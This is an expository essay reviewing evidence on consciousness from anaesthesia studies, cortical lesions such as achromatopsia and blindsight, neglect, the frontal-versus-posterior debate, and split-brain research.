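A patient who is dreaming under anaesthesia cannot squeeze a hand to show it, so researchers have to wake people and ask. Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023) did this with 39 healthy young men in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*. They raised the dose of propofol or dexmedetomidine until each man no longer responded to any of the sentences they played to him. Then, while still giving the drug, they called his name, nudged his shoulder and asked what he had experienced. They repeated this with the men who became unresponsive again. Finally, they raised the drug concentration by 50%, stopped the drug and interviewed everyone who recovered.

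The men reported some experience in about 70 per cent of the 76 interviews. Most of these reports included something from the laboratory, such as the scanner or the researchers, and 62 per cent included dreamlike material. Men who could not be roused had more of the drug in their blood, but among those who gave interviews, recall did not depend on the concentration. When the same men slept in the scanner weeks later, they reported experiences after 64 per cent of awakenings from non-REM sleep, about the same rate as with the drug.

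Other studies found different rates. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, 15 of 18 volunteers interviewed after dexmedetomidine reported disconnected experiences, as did 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 4 of 11 after propofol. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with almost 88,000 participants. Large clinical trials typically found that 3 to 8 per cent of patients remembered a dream, while laboratory studies often found 40 to 80 per cent.

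Sikka and colleagues attribute most of that difference to forgetting. Hospital patients receive several drugs at once, wake in a noisy recovery room and may not see an interviewer until the next day, while laboratory volunteers answer within minutes. In a small study, Sikka's group encouraged surgical patients beforehand to expect dreams, woke them gently and questioned them at once, and 93 per cent reported a dream. The encouragement may also have led some patients to report a dream when they were unsure, so the figure is probably too high. But if the true figure is even close to that, many people who remember nothing from an operation have forgotten a dream.

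A dream report does not show that someone was dreaming while the surgeon was cutting, because anaesthetic wears off gradually and the dream may have occurred in the last few minutes before waking. Sikka and colleagues think that repeated awakenings with continuous EEG could help settle the timing.

### Does complexity track dreams?

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, gave each drug to six volunteers until they no longer responded at all, and recorded the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse is. Propofol and xenon both lowered the index. Under propofol the activity stayed near the magnetic coil, while under xenon it spread over the whole cortex as one stereotyped wave. Under ketamine the response was as complex as in wakefulness.

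After propofol and xenon, nobody described an experience except one xenon volunteer, who had a vague impression from just before waking. After ketamine, all six volunteers described long, vivid dreams. The volunteers had looked equally unconscious under all three drugs, but the index separated those who later reported dreams from those who did not.

But all the volunteers who dreamed had received ketamine, and none of the others had. Any difference between ketamine and the other drugs, including in their effects on memory, could account for the whole result. All six volunteers given propofol reported nothing. If they had been as likely to report something as Valli's volunteers, this would happen less than once in a thousand tries. At the 36 per cent reporting rate found in the scanner study, it would happen about 7 per cent of the time. Sarasso's volunteers were more deeply anaesthetised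 than Valli's, who could still be woken. The deeper dose may have stopped them dreaming, or it may equally have stopped them storing their dreams in memory.

The better comparison is between people on the same drug, some of whom dream. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) sedated 20 volunteers until only shouting their name and squeezing a shoulder muscle would rouse them, then woke them a total of 52 times. Reports were missing or unintelligible after 23 awakenings. After the other 29, volunteers reported an experience 24 times and clearly reported "nothing" five times.

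There is some reason to trust the reports. The researchers had told the volunteers beforehand that "nothing" was just as interesting an answer, and after each awakening they checked that the volunteers could repeat five words and did not invent answers to trick questions. Yet a variant of the complexity index fell from about 54 in wakefulness to 22 under sedation, and within sedation it was no higher before dream reports than before blanks. A simpler measure of EEG complexity did not distinguish dream reports from blanks either.

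With only five blanks, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the magnetic pulses stopped a minute before each awakening, so the dreams may have come after them. Still, these volunteers had low complexity scores and mostly said that they had been experiencing something. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling low-complexity states unconscious. That goes further than 29 usable answers can support, but their result does weaken the inference that a low score means no experience, at least at doses from which people can still be roused. The case for calling some brain-injured patients unconscious relied partly on the same inference, but also on other evidence.

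### Which abilities come back first

Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, studied how people recover from deep anaesthesia. They anaesthetised 30 healthy volunteers with propofol and kept them unconscious for three hours with isoflurane, at a concentration higher than surgery usually requires to keep patients still. Another 30 stayed awake, reading or watching television, so that the researchers could account for improvement on the tests through practice. Every 30 seconds, the researchers played the anaesthetised group a recorded command to squeeze the left or right hand. When a volunteer had correctly followed two sets of commands in a row, the researchers counted consciousness as restored and began six computer tests, which they repeated every half hour for three hours.

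Abstract reasoning, which depends on the prefrontal cortex, was among the first abilities to return, although the researchers had expected the most sophisticated ones to come back last. The companion analysis *Distinct and Dissociable EEG Networks Are Associated With Recovery of Cognitive Function* reports that scores for abstract reasoning had hardly fallen at the first test. Simple movement speed returned within about 30 minutes, memory for new objects and working memory within about an hour, and sustained attention within about an hour and a half. After three hours the volunteers were about as accurate as the controls on five of the six tests, though still slower on four.

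EEG activity over the front of the head had also regained its normal irregularity in the two minutes before the volunteers first responded. Mashour and colleagues regard this as consistent with the global neuronal workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex makes it available to the rest of the brain. However, they defined the return of consciousness as obeying commands, so they measured the return of access. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access could accept all these results and still suppose that the volunteers felt the masks on their faces for some minutes before they could squeeze a hand.

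For up to an hour after waking from anaesthesia, people can reason and hold a conversation but form poor memories of what happens to them. Many patients chat to a nurse in the recovery room and later insist that they first woke up on the ward. As with Wearing, a witness can correct them.

### What a reversible loss adds

Anaesthesia provides evidence that lesions cannot, because an anaesthetist can compare the same person before, during and after the drug takes effect, and can repeat the comparison. Researchers who study strokes must compare injured people with others, or with guesses about how the patient was before. When responses disappear as the drug goes in and return as it wears off, a hidden third cause is very implausible.

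Anaesthesia also leaves the brain tissue intact. A stroke kills cells, and the remaining cells may have reorganised by the time anyone tests the patient. Mashour's volunteers lost every response for three hours and had nearly all their abilities back by evening. If their experience disappeared too, then an intact brain is not enough for experience, which also depends on what the brain is doing from moment to moment.

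Anaesthetists can also vary the dose, which allows a test of Hume's idea that mind and body change in proportion. The changes are not smoothly proportional. Kordas describes people who stopped reacting to clicks before they stopped reacting to speech, and abrupt changes in brain networks after small increases in propofol around the point where responses disappear. Under ketamine, the complexity of rats' brain responses barely changed at the lowest dose that made them unresponsive, and fell at twice that dose. Animals also tend to wake at a lower concentration than the one that put them under. So a person can go from full alertness to no detectable response in a few minutes, with a fairly sharp step on the way. Dementia causes some of the same decline over years, and behaviour that suggests feeling remains until near the end.

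Anaesthesia does not show which part of the brain consciousness depends on. A drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole brain, and even when a tiny injection into a single site in the brainstem knocks out a rat, it acts by changing activity elsewhere. Baron and Devor say they have not yet checked whether those rats stop forming memories.

### Absent or forgotten

No report made afterwards could show that experience was absent, since Wearing would have given the same report. Objective differences between people who report dreams and people who report nothing would help, and researchers have found some. Kordas describes a study that woke volunteers repeatedly, in which those who reported no experience had shown less activity in the cingulate cortex than those who reported dreams. But none of ten EEG measures proposed as signs of consciousness responded only to whether people were having an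 experience. Several tracked whether people were in touch with their surroundings. A brain that is storing a dream may also look different from one that is not, so even a measure that matched the reports perfectly could not show whether people had no experience or did not remember it.

Tests for memories that people do not know they have do not settle the question either. In 43 of 119 groups of patients, words or sounds played during anaesthesia or deep sedation had some effect on later performance, although the patients could not recall them. This shows that these patients took in information, but not that they experienced it, since people with blindsight also take in information that they say they do not experience.

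There is independent evidence for forgetting in light anaesthesia, but not in deep anaesthesia. Under light anaesthesia, some patients squeeze a hand and later remember nothing, and others describe dreams if someone wakes them soon enough. Under deep anaesthesia, patients stop squeezing and nobody can rouse them to ask. The EEG may also alternate between bursts of activity and periods of near inactivity, as it did in some of Mashour's volunteers. Someone who thinks vivid experience continues through those inactive periods has to explain how it could do so when the cortex is barely active, and cannot cite the failure to remember it as evidence.

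Deep anaesthesia therefore probably ends the kind of experience that the cortex supports. This conclusion rests on the state of the brain and a view about what experience requires, and very little on the patient's blank memory, so someone who thinks that raw feeling arises in the brainstem has no strong reason to accept it. Blank reports would be stronger evidence if a drug could make people unresponsive while sparing their memory. The mice without α5 receptors came close to that condition, but mice cannot report what they experienced.

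## Damage to the cortex that removes one kind of experience

Patients who lose a small area of cortex usually stay awake and can still talk, remember and answer questions, so they can describe what is missing from their experience while it is missing. Some of the losses they describe are very narrow.

### Colour, motion and faces

In cerebral achromatopsia, brain damage removes colour vision although the eyes still work. Patients say that everything looks grey. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, almost every recorded case involves damage on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke, to the lingual gyrus and the back of the fusiform gyrus, two neighbouring folds on the underside of the brain. Many patients still see brightness normally. Some easily see a figure that differs from its background only in colour, but cannot tell the two colours apart, according to *Translucence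 perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour*. Signals about wavelength must still be reaching the cortex in these patients, even though they do not experience them as colour.

Damage on one side of the brain removes colour from only half of the visual field. An examiner can demonstrate this by moving a coloured object from the affected half into the other, where its colour suddenly appears.

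*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* describes L.M., a woman living in Munich who suffered bleeding on both sides of her brain in October 1978. The psychologist Josef Zihl examined her in 1980, when she was 43, and she told him that she could no longer see movement. People changed position so suddenly that she lost track of them, she had great difficulty crossing roads, and she could hardly shop when the supermarket was busy. The neurologist who referred her had never heard of such a condition and thought that the cause might be partly psychological. Doctors now call the condition akinetopsia. *Akinetopsia* describes other patients who saw liquid hang frozen in mid-air as they poured it.

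L.M.'s damage included V5, an area towards the back of the cortex that specialises in motion, but *Area V5* notes that the damage extended well beyond this area. She could still see some slow movement and reach for slowly moving objects. Her case shows that someone can lose most of the experience of motion and still see objects, but it cannot show that damage to V5 alone causes this loss.

In prosopagnosia, people cannot recognise familiar faces. A man may see that he is looking at a face and describe its nose and eyes, but not know that it is his wife's until she speaks. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back?*, link the condition to damage in a small part of the right fusiform gyrus. Surgeons can disrupt conscious patients' perception of faces by electrically stimulating the same area.

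Prosopagnosia is a less clear case of a lost experience than the loss of colour vision, because the patient still sees the face and may have lost only the knowledge of whose it is. In the 1980s the neuroscientists Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio found that two patients sweated slightly more when they saw familiar faces they did not recognise than when they saw strangers' faces. Their brains had registered something about who the familiar people were, but the patients could not use it to identify them.

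These losses often occur together, because the areas involved are close together. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites a survey of 83 people with cerebral colour loss, 72 per cent of whom also had prosopagnosia. The cases are still good evidence for the second premise of the argument from brain damage, that some injuries change what a person experiences. The obvious reply is that the injury only cuts off information, as a blindfold does.

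### Colour lost from imagination and dreams

A blindfolded person can still picture a red bus, so if achromatopsia merely cut off incoming colour signals, patients should be able to imagine colours as well as they did before.

Some people who lose their colour vision through brain damage can no longer imagine or dream in colour either. In 1987 the neurologist Oliver Sacks and the ophthalmologist Robert Wasserman described a painter, Jonathan I., who lost his colour vision after a car accident. His food looked grey and disgusted him, and closing his eyes did not help, because the tomato he pictured was also black. His dreams, once vividly coloured, were now black and white. He still knew facts about colour and could even give the catalogue numbers of particular shades, so his trouble was not a general loss of memory.

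This is hard to reconcile with the instrument theory, on which brain damage affects only the mind's input and output. Dreaming needs no input from the eyes, so an intact mind that had seen colours for sixty years should be able to dream in them. A defender can answer that the mind also needs the brain to imagine, but this gives up part of the theory, because the brain then does more than carry messages to and from the mind.

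The evidence comes from one man's description of his dreams, and other patients differ from him. In 1997 Paolo Bartolomeo and his colleagues described a woman with achromatopsia who could still imagine colours vividly, so seeing a colour and picturing it cannot depend on exactly the same tissue. In *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine*, Thorudottir, Sigurdardottir and colleagues (2020) studied a man who lost all visual imagery after a stroke at the back of both hemispheres. They compared him with three other patients who had strokes in the same territory and with a second architect whose stroke had affected only the right side. The patients shared many difficulties, but only he could not picture things. The only damage unique to him was in a small patch of the left fusiform gyrus and part of the right lingual gyrus.

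### Blindsight

Patients who lose colour or motion vision say that something is missing, and their test results mostly confirm it. In blindsight, patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still do better than chance when guessing what is there. In 1973 surgeons removed part of the right primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, from a man known as D.B. He then reported seeing nothing to the left of where he was looking. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked him to guess where a light had flashed. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B. did only slightly better than chance when he answered by moving his eyes, but he was clearly accurate when he pointed, especially with larger lights. He could also guess well above chance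 whether he was facing an X or an O.

Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, explains how this is possible. The eyes send fibres to ten places in the brain, and the routes that bypass the primary visual cortex contain five times as many fibres as the nerve from one ear. Weiskrantz also answers the suspicion that patients were detecting light that had strayed into the part of the visual field where they could see. Everyone has a small natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could not detect a light that fell on that spot, so the light was not straying, but they did detect the same light in the surrounding region where they claimed to be blind.

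Later studies concentrated on G.Y., who lost most of the primary visual cortex on his left side in a road accident when he was eight. Weiskrantz's team gave him four keys. He used two to report which way a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and two to report whether he had experienced anything. As the spot became fainter, he reported experiences on far fewer trials but still judged the direction well. Monkeys without primary visual cortex behave similarly. They can locate a light on their blind side, but if they also have a panel for "no light", they respond to the light by pressing that panel.

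On the usual interpretation, such patients have some information without the experience that normally comes with it. Other researchers think the patients have a faint experience that they do not count as seeing.

### How a cautious threshold can look like blindness

The disagreement depends on signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide whether they have noticed something faint. Suppose every flash of light and every blank interval produces a signal of varying strength in a woman's visual system. Blanks average 0 and flashes average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Because the signal strengths overlap, she needs a threshold above which she will say "yes, I saw it".

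In a forced-choice test, she does not need a threshold. The examiner flashes the light in one of two intervals and asks which one, and she picks the interval with the stronger signal. This table shows how often she would give each answer with a neutral threshold of 0.5 and a cautious one of 2.5.

| | Neutral threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to a flash | 69% | 7% |
| Says "yes" to a blank | 31% | under 1% |
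| Picks the right interval | 76% | 76% |

The light has the same effect on her visual system in both columns. With the cautious threshold, she misses 93 of every 100 flashes, so a doctor who mapped her vision by asking what she saw would mark the region as blind, even though she would "guess" correctly three times out of four.

The size of the shift is realistic. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) cites experiments by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey in which G.Y.'s threshold was about two standard deviations above neutral when he had to say yes or no, as in the example, and about neutral in forced choice. For moving targets, this difference accounted for the whole gap between what G.Y. reported and what he could do.

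Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision that is so poor and unlike ordinary sight that they are reluctant to call it seeing. He predicts that they will report more if asked differently. When researchers told the patient G.Y. to press a button whenever he saw something, he pressed almost only for lights at the very centre of his vision. When they told him to press it whenever he was aware of something, he also responded across large parts of his blind field. G.Y. has compared the experience of movement there to a black shadow on a black background.

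Two other patients gave similar results. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested a woman, G.R., who reported no awareness when she had to choose between "seen" and "not seen". On a four-point scale running from no experience to a clear one, she reported vague experiences, and these seemed to account for all her correct answers above chance. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found much the same in a patient, S.L. Once she had the option of "weak experience", she chose it on many trials where she had previously said she was guessing.

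### The reply to Phillips

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that blindsight patients are sometimes aware of something, but doubt that this awareness explains what the patients can do. A patient who senses only that something happened has no basis for saying whether it was a vertical or a horizontal line. They also note that S.L. performed at chance on four of her five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half of the trials, so her reports may have had little to do with the features she was judging.

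Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed G.Y. fainter images on his good side, so that he judged images equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on his good side and 3 per cent on his blind side. If the signals were equally strong, his threshold for reporting awareness must have been about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he was not simply being timid. But those bets tracked his accuracy less well, as if he knew he was doing well overall but not which answers were right.

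Phillips had already denied that equal performance means equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lamp that a traffic light means stop, so he does as well as other drivers without seeing what they see. If G.Y. was using a strange and uninformative experience on one side and ordinary sight on the other, he might well set different thresholds for calling each one awareness.

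Michel and Lau answer that a high threshold need not come from people being reluctant to say they saw something. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but we do not then see faint elephants. The brain may have its own threshold, below which activity produces no experience, and damage to the visual cortex may leave signals too weak to reach it. Someone with that problem and someone merely reluctant to say "yes" would score the same on every row of the table, so we cannot use the theory to tell them apart without other evidence.

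Recent work suggests that complete unawareness is unusual. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight people with cerebral blindness reported something in the blind field at least occasionally, though four did so on fewer than one trial in ten. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* found that performance and reported awareness rose and fell together in stroke patients who trained their blind fields. These findings support Phillips's view of most patients, but Michel and Lau's argument depends only on the rare patients who are completely unaware.

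Neither side thinks that ordinary visual experience survives, and the evidence for this does not depend on anyone's threshold for saying they see something. In forced-choice tests, D.B. could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. G.Y. told red from blue 92 per cent of the time when the colours appeared suddenly, but performed at chance (48 per cent) when he opened his eyes after they had appeared. He was apparently detecting a change that was more noticeable for one colour than for the other. With the loss of the primary visual cortex, these patients lost the ability to see shape, colour and objects, whether or not some faint experience remains.

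### One-sided neglect

After damage to the right side of the brain, often in the parietal lobe, some people ignore what is on their left. They leave the food on the left half of the plate and shave only the right side of their face. This condition is called neglect. Ro and Rafal (2017) explain that it differs from blindness in half of the visual field because a patient with a blind half-field can make up for it by moving her eyes, while a patient with neglect does not search the neglected side. Neglect patients also miss objects on the left more often when something appears on the right at the same time.

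In 1988 the psychologists John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with neglect two drawings of a house, one above the other. The drawings were identical except that flames came out of the left side of one house. She said the houses were the same. When they asked which she would rather live in, she thought the question was silly, but she usually chose the house that was not on fire.

Something about the flames had influenced her choice. She may have processed them without experiencing them, or she may have had a weak experience of them that she did not notice or could not describe. In *Consciousness and Criterion*, Phillips argues that studies of neglect face the same problem as studies of blindsight, since a patient who denies a difference may be applying a cautious threshold for reporting one. The finding also did not hold for every patient. When Edoardo Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi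 repeated the test with other patients, some consistently preferred the burning house.

Bisiach had earlier shown that neglect extends to imagination. He and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients in Milan to imagine standing at one end of the cathedral square and to describe it. The patients left out the buildings that would have been on their left. When asked to imagine the view from the opposite end, they described the buildings they had omitted and left out those they had named. Unlike Jonathan I., who could not picture red at all, these patients remembered the whole square and could picture either half, depending on where they imagined standing.

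Neglect looks more like a failure of access than achromatopsia does, because the visual cortex is often undamaged and patients may notice an object on the left if someone draws their attention to it. As with Block's pneumatic drill, they may already have been experiencing the object without access to the experience, or attention may have created the experience. But unlike the person in Block's example, who eventually notices the drill, a patient with neglect may never notice the object.

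### People who deny their own deficit

Some patients with neglect also insist that nothing is wrong with them, which neurologists call anosognosia. A woman whose left arm is paralysed may say that she can clap, and a man blinded by damage to the visual cortex may walk into furniture and blame the lighting. Boly and colleagues mention that people with severe loss of colour vision (achromatopsia) may also be unaware of it, which would be very surprising if they saw the world lose its colour.

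People who lose colour vision may not notice, because noticing an absence requires a comparison. Someone who can no longer picture colours, and who pays less attention to them, has nothing to compare the grey with. Similarly, people don't see a hole at the natural blind spot in each eye. By contrast, Jonathan I., a painter with an exceptional knowledge of colour, knew at once that something was wrong.

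Blindsight shows that a patient's report of seeing nothing does not prove that visual experience is absent. Denial of blindness raises a similar problem for reports of seeing. A blind man who says he can see may be having visual images and mistaking them for sight, or he may have no visual experience and falsely believe that he does. Even if he is sincere, his report does not settle which is true.

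Patients may still store information that they deny. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran ran cold water into the left ear of a woman who denied that her left arm was paralysed. This procedure briefly shifts attention to the left. She then admitted that the arm was paralysed and had been for days, but later she denied it again. She must have recorded the paralysis while she was denying it, although that does not show that she was conscious of it.

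### Does experience need the front of the brain?

Researchers disagree about which part of the brain turns information into experience. Some theories, including the global neuronal workspace theory and higher-order theories, give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. According to higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious when another part of the brain, usually the prefrontal cortex, represents it in a certain way. Opponents of these theories think that the sensory areas towards the back are enough, and that the front is needed only for thinking about an experience and reporting it.

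Boly and colleagues take the second view and rely largely on lesions. In the 1930s a surgeon removed much of both frontal lobes from a man known as Patient A. He later toured a neurological institute with a party that included two distinguished neurologists, who noticed nothing unusual for more than an hour. Another man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes, and he later married, raised two children and never complained about his perception. Damage towards the back of the brain can remove the experience of colours, faces or motion, while damage at the front rarely removes any specific kind of experience. Electrically stimulating the back of the brain also produces flashes, sounds or feelings of touch much more reliably than stimulating the front.

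In a companion article, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that these old cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Drawings of Patient A's brain show large parts of the right prefrontal cortex still in place, and the surgeons in another much-cited case removed only about a third of the frontal lobes. An intact side may take over from a damaged one. Knight had examined patients who had lost nearly all of the outer prefrontal cortex on both sides, and he found them almost completely disconnected from the world. Such patients rarely appear in published studies because they cannot take part in tests.

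Knight's patients could not take part, which also makes them poor evidence. Boly and colleagues note that damage to the middle of the frontal lobes can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients follow the examiner with their eyes but do not speak or obey. Those who recover typically say that they were conscious all along but lacked the will to respond. Knight's patients may have been in a similar state.

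Smaller injuries give a clearer result. Odegaard and colleagues cite a study in which patients with prefrontal damage could still judge images normally, but their confidence was up to 50 per cent less reliable as a guide to whether their answers were right. People who think that experience includes some sense of its own clarity count this as damage to experience, while their opponents count it as damage to judgement about experience. Both sides accept these measurements, so more of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

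*A little history goes a long way* gives two further findings that support a role for the prefrontal cortex in conscious experience. Scans of one blindsight patient showed more prefrontal activity when he saw consciously than when he did not. In another experiment, monkeys whose visual cortex had lost its connections to the frontal and parietal areas behaved as if they were blind. But a monkey that still had visual experience and could not use it would behave the same way.

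Michel's *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* adds evidence from healthy people. When someone looks at an ambiguous picture, their perception flips between two interpretations, and magnetic pulses to the inferior frontal cortex change how often this happens. So the frontal cortex influences these flips rather than merely reacting to them. Michel concedes that the frontal cortex may only help select what becomes conscious, without being part of the experience itself.

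### The 2025 experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to settle part of this dispute. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration in a physical system, which its supporters locate mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. The team then used fMRI, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside it to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time.

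Neither theory did well. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicts, but the team did not find the sustained synchrony among areas there that the theory also requires. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of thing people were looking at, but little about some other features they plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned. Workspace theorists had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but it was mostly missing.

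These results somewhat favour the view that visual experience arises in the back of the brain. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside people's skulls, also finds that the evidence broadly fits sensory areas beyond the primary ones. However, everyone in the 2025 experiment saw the pictures consciously, so it shows which activity accompanies experience, not which activity is necessary for it. A theorist who thinks the front of the brain is needed can say that a small, scattered prefrontal signal is enough.

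### How to tell that experience has gone

No patient's report can settle alone whether an experience is lost or only access to it, but the two losses should show up differently in tests. If the experience is lost, the missing content should stay missing when the test does not depend on a threshold, as shape did for D.B. It should also be missing however the person might arrive at it. Jonathan I. meets this second condition because he lost colour from sight, imagination and dreams. The Milan patients do not, because they could describe the missing half of the square when they imagined turning round.

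Evidence that an experience is lost, and not just the ability to report it, is stronger when the person can clearly still report everything else. Someone who has lost colour from half of the visual field uses the same words and the same judgement for both halves. She calls a card grey on one side and red on the other, so neither poor memory nor a general reluctance to speak can explain the difference. A narrow break between the colour area for one side and the systems for speech could still explain it.

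The state of the tissue is relevant to whether the patient still has an experience she cannot use. If the cells that represent colour are alive and responding normally, and only their onward connections have failed, she may still have such an experience. Neglect may sometimes be like this. If the cells are dead, the rest of the brain has no representation of colour to access. A theorist who claims that she still experiences red then has to explain what in the brain makes it an experience of red rather than green.

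A few people stop seeing colour during the aura of a migraine, and when it returns they remember a grey world, not a coloured one that they were unable to describe. This is some evidence that the experience of colour had gone. But people cannot remember experiences that never reached memory, so their recollections cannot rule out colours that they experienced without access. Even Block, who thinks such experiences are possible, holds that they depend on sensory activity, and he would not expect them to survive the loss of the cortex that produces it.

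## Severing the connections between the two halves of the brain

Surgeons sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, leaving both halves alive and awake. If experience depends closely on how the brain is wired, the operation might leave two separate streams of experience in one head. That would challenge the old belief that the mind has no parts and so cannot be divided.

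The corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy that drugs do not control, so that a seizure starting in one hemisphere cannot easily spread to the other. The operation, called a callosotomy, is now rare. Afterwards patients say they feel unchanged, and the people around them see one ordinary person. Joseph Bogen, who described some of the early cases, called this their "social ordinariness". Nobody has systematically observed these patients outside the laboratory, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the operation does to consciousness.

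### Testing one hemisphere at a time

In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga, at the California Institute of Technology, found ways to give information to only one hemisphere. If you stare at a dot, both eyes send what they see to the right of it first to your left hemisphere, and what they see to the left first to your right hemisphere. A word flashed beside the dot too briefly for the eyes to move therefore reaches one hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand and cannot speak.

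*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical trial. The word "hot" appears to the left of the dot and "dog" to the right. When asked what they saw, the patient says "dog". When asked to draw it with the left hand, the patient draws a fire. The right hemisphere received "hot" and understood it well enough to draw a fire, but could not say the word. The left hemisphere could speak but had received only "dog". The patient never reports "hot dog", although the brain has taken in both words.

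Touch gives similar results. Bekir and colleagues tested a woman known as TJ, whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. When they blindfolded her and put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there. But when they touched one of her fingers and asked her to point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand, she was right all 26 times. When she had to point to the matching spot on the other hand, she was right only 4 times out of 30, which is no better than guessing.

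TJ resembles the blindsight patients, who also deny detecting things that their behaviour shows they detected. But they have lost the cortex that normally handles the signals, and their remaining processing is crude. TJ's right hemisphere was intact and received normal signals from her hand. This makes it much harder to believe that nothing in her felt the touch.

### One stream, two, or no whole number

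Sperry concluded that each hemisphere has its own conscious experience. According to Hurley's *Unity and Objectivity* (1994), the philosopher Derek Parfit counted a mind as divided if it has two sets of experiences and no single state of awareness includes both. On this view, Sperry's conclusion means that one stream of the patient's experience includes reading "hot", another includes reading "dog", and no experience includes both.

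Others think there is only one stream of consciousness. On this view, the right hemisphere might work without any experience, as a sophisticated automaton. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, find this hard to believe, because the right hemisphere can match a picture to a word or a related object, remember it for a later test, and start an appropriate action that the speaking hemisphere knows nothing about.

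Or perhaps one subject has all the experiences but cannot put them together. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of step. The philosopher Tim Bayne defends a version of this view in which experience stays unified and only access to it is divided, so the patient experiences both words together but cannot use them together. De Haan and colleagues find some support for the view in healthy people, who can follow moving objects on both sides at once. Each hemisphere tracks its own half of the scene more or less independently, yet the person seems to experience the whole. However, nothing a patient could say or do would distinguish this unity from two separate streams.

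The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in these patients, because they are too well coordinated to count as two people and too disconnected to count as one. He thought this undermined "the idea of a single person, a single subject of experience and action", as *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes him. A related proposal is that the two streams of consciousness overlap. Both hemispheres receive signals from the same brainstem, so a patient might have a single feeling of alarm that belongs to both streams, while each stream contains sights that the other lacks. Marcel (1994), in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, finds such partial unity hard to imagine, though being unable to imagine it from the inside may show little about whether it is possible.

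According to *Splitting the difference* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter thinks that a split-brain patient is two thinking things but one person. Her view fits both the laboratory results and patients' ordinary social behavior, but it requires giving up the assumption that each person has exactly one mind.

Conflicting answers do not prove that a person has two streams of consciousness. Marcel asked ten healthy people to report whether a very faint light had come on by blinking, pressing a button and speaking. On some trials they answered yes with the button but said no, without noticing the contradiction. Hardly anyone would say that these people had two minds. But the light was barely visible, whereas split-brain patients give conflicting answers about words and objects that they have plenty of chance to recognise.

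### The challenge from Pinto's patients

Yair Pinto's group at the University of Amsterdam questioned the standard description in *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017), which reports tests of two patients with completely severed corpora callosa. Like earlier patients, they could not compare things in the left and right halves of their visual field. But they could say whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and they identified it and located it well above chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, even on trials where they were confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

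If only the right hemisphere sees what is on the left, a patient should respond to things there much better with the left hand than with the right. de Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching words to pictures when they appeared on the right, whichever way he answered. So each hemisphere had its own strengths, but both could use the whole body to respond.

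Volz and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen without a single consciousness. Some fibres still join the hemispheres below the cortex and can carry rough information about location. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, enough for simple pointing. Finally, one hemisphere can cue the other through the body they share, for example with a tiny movement of the eyes or face that the other detects.

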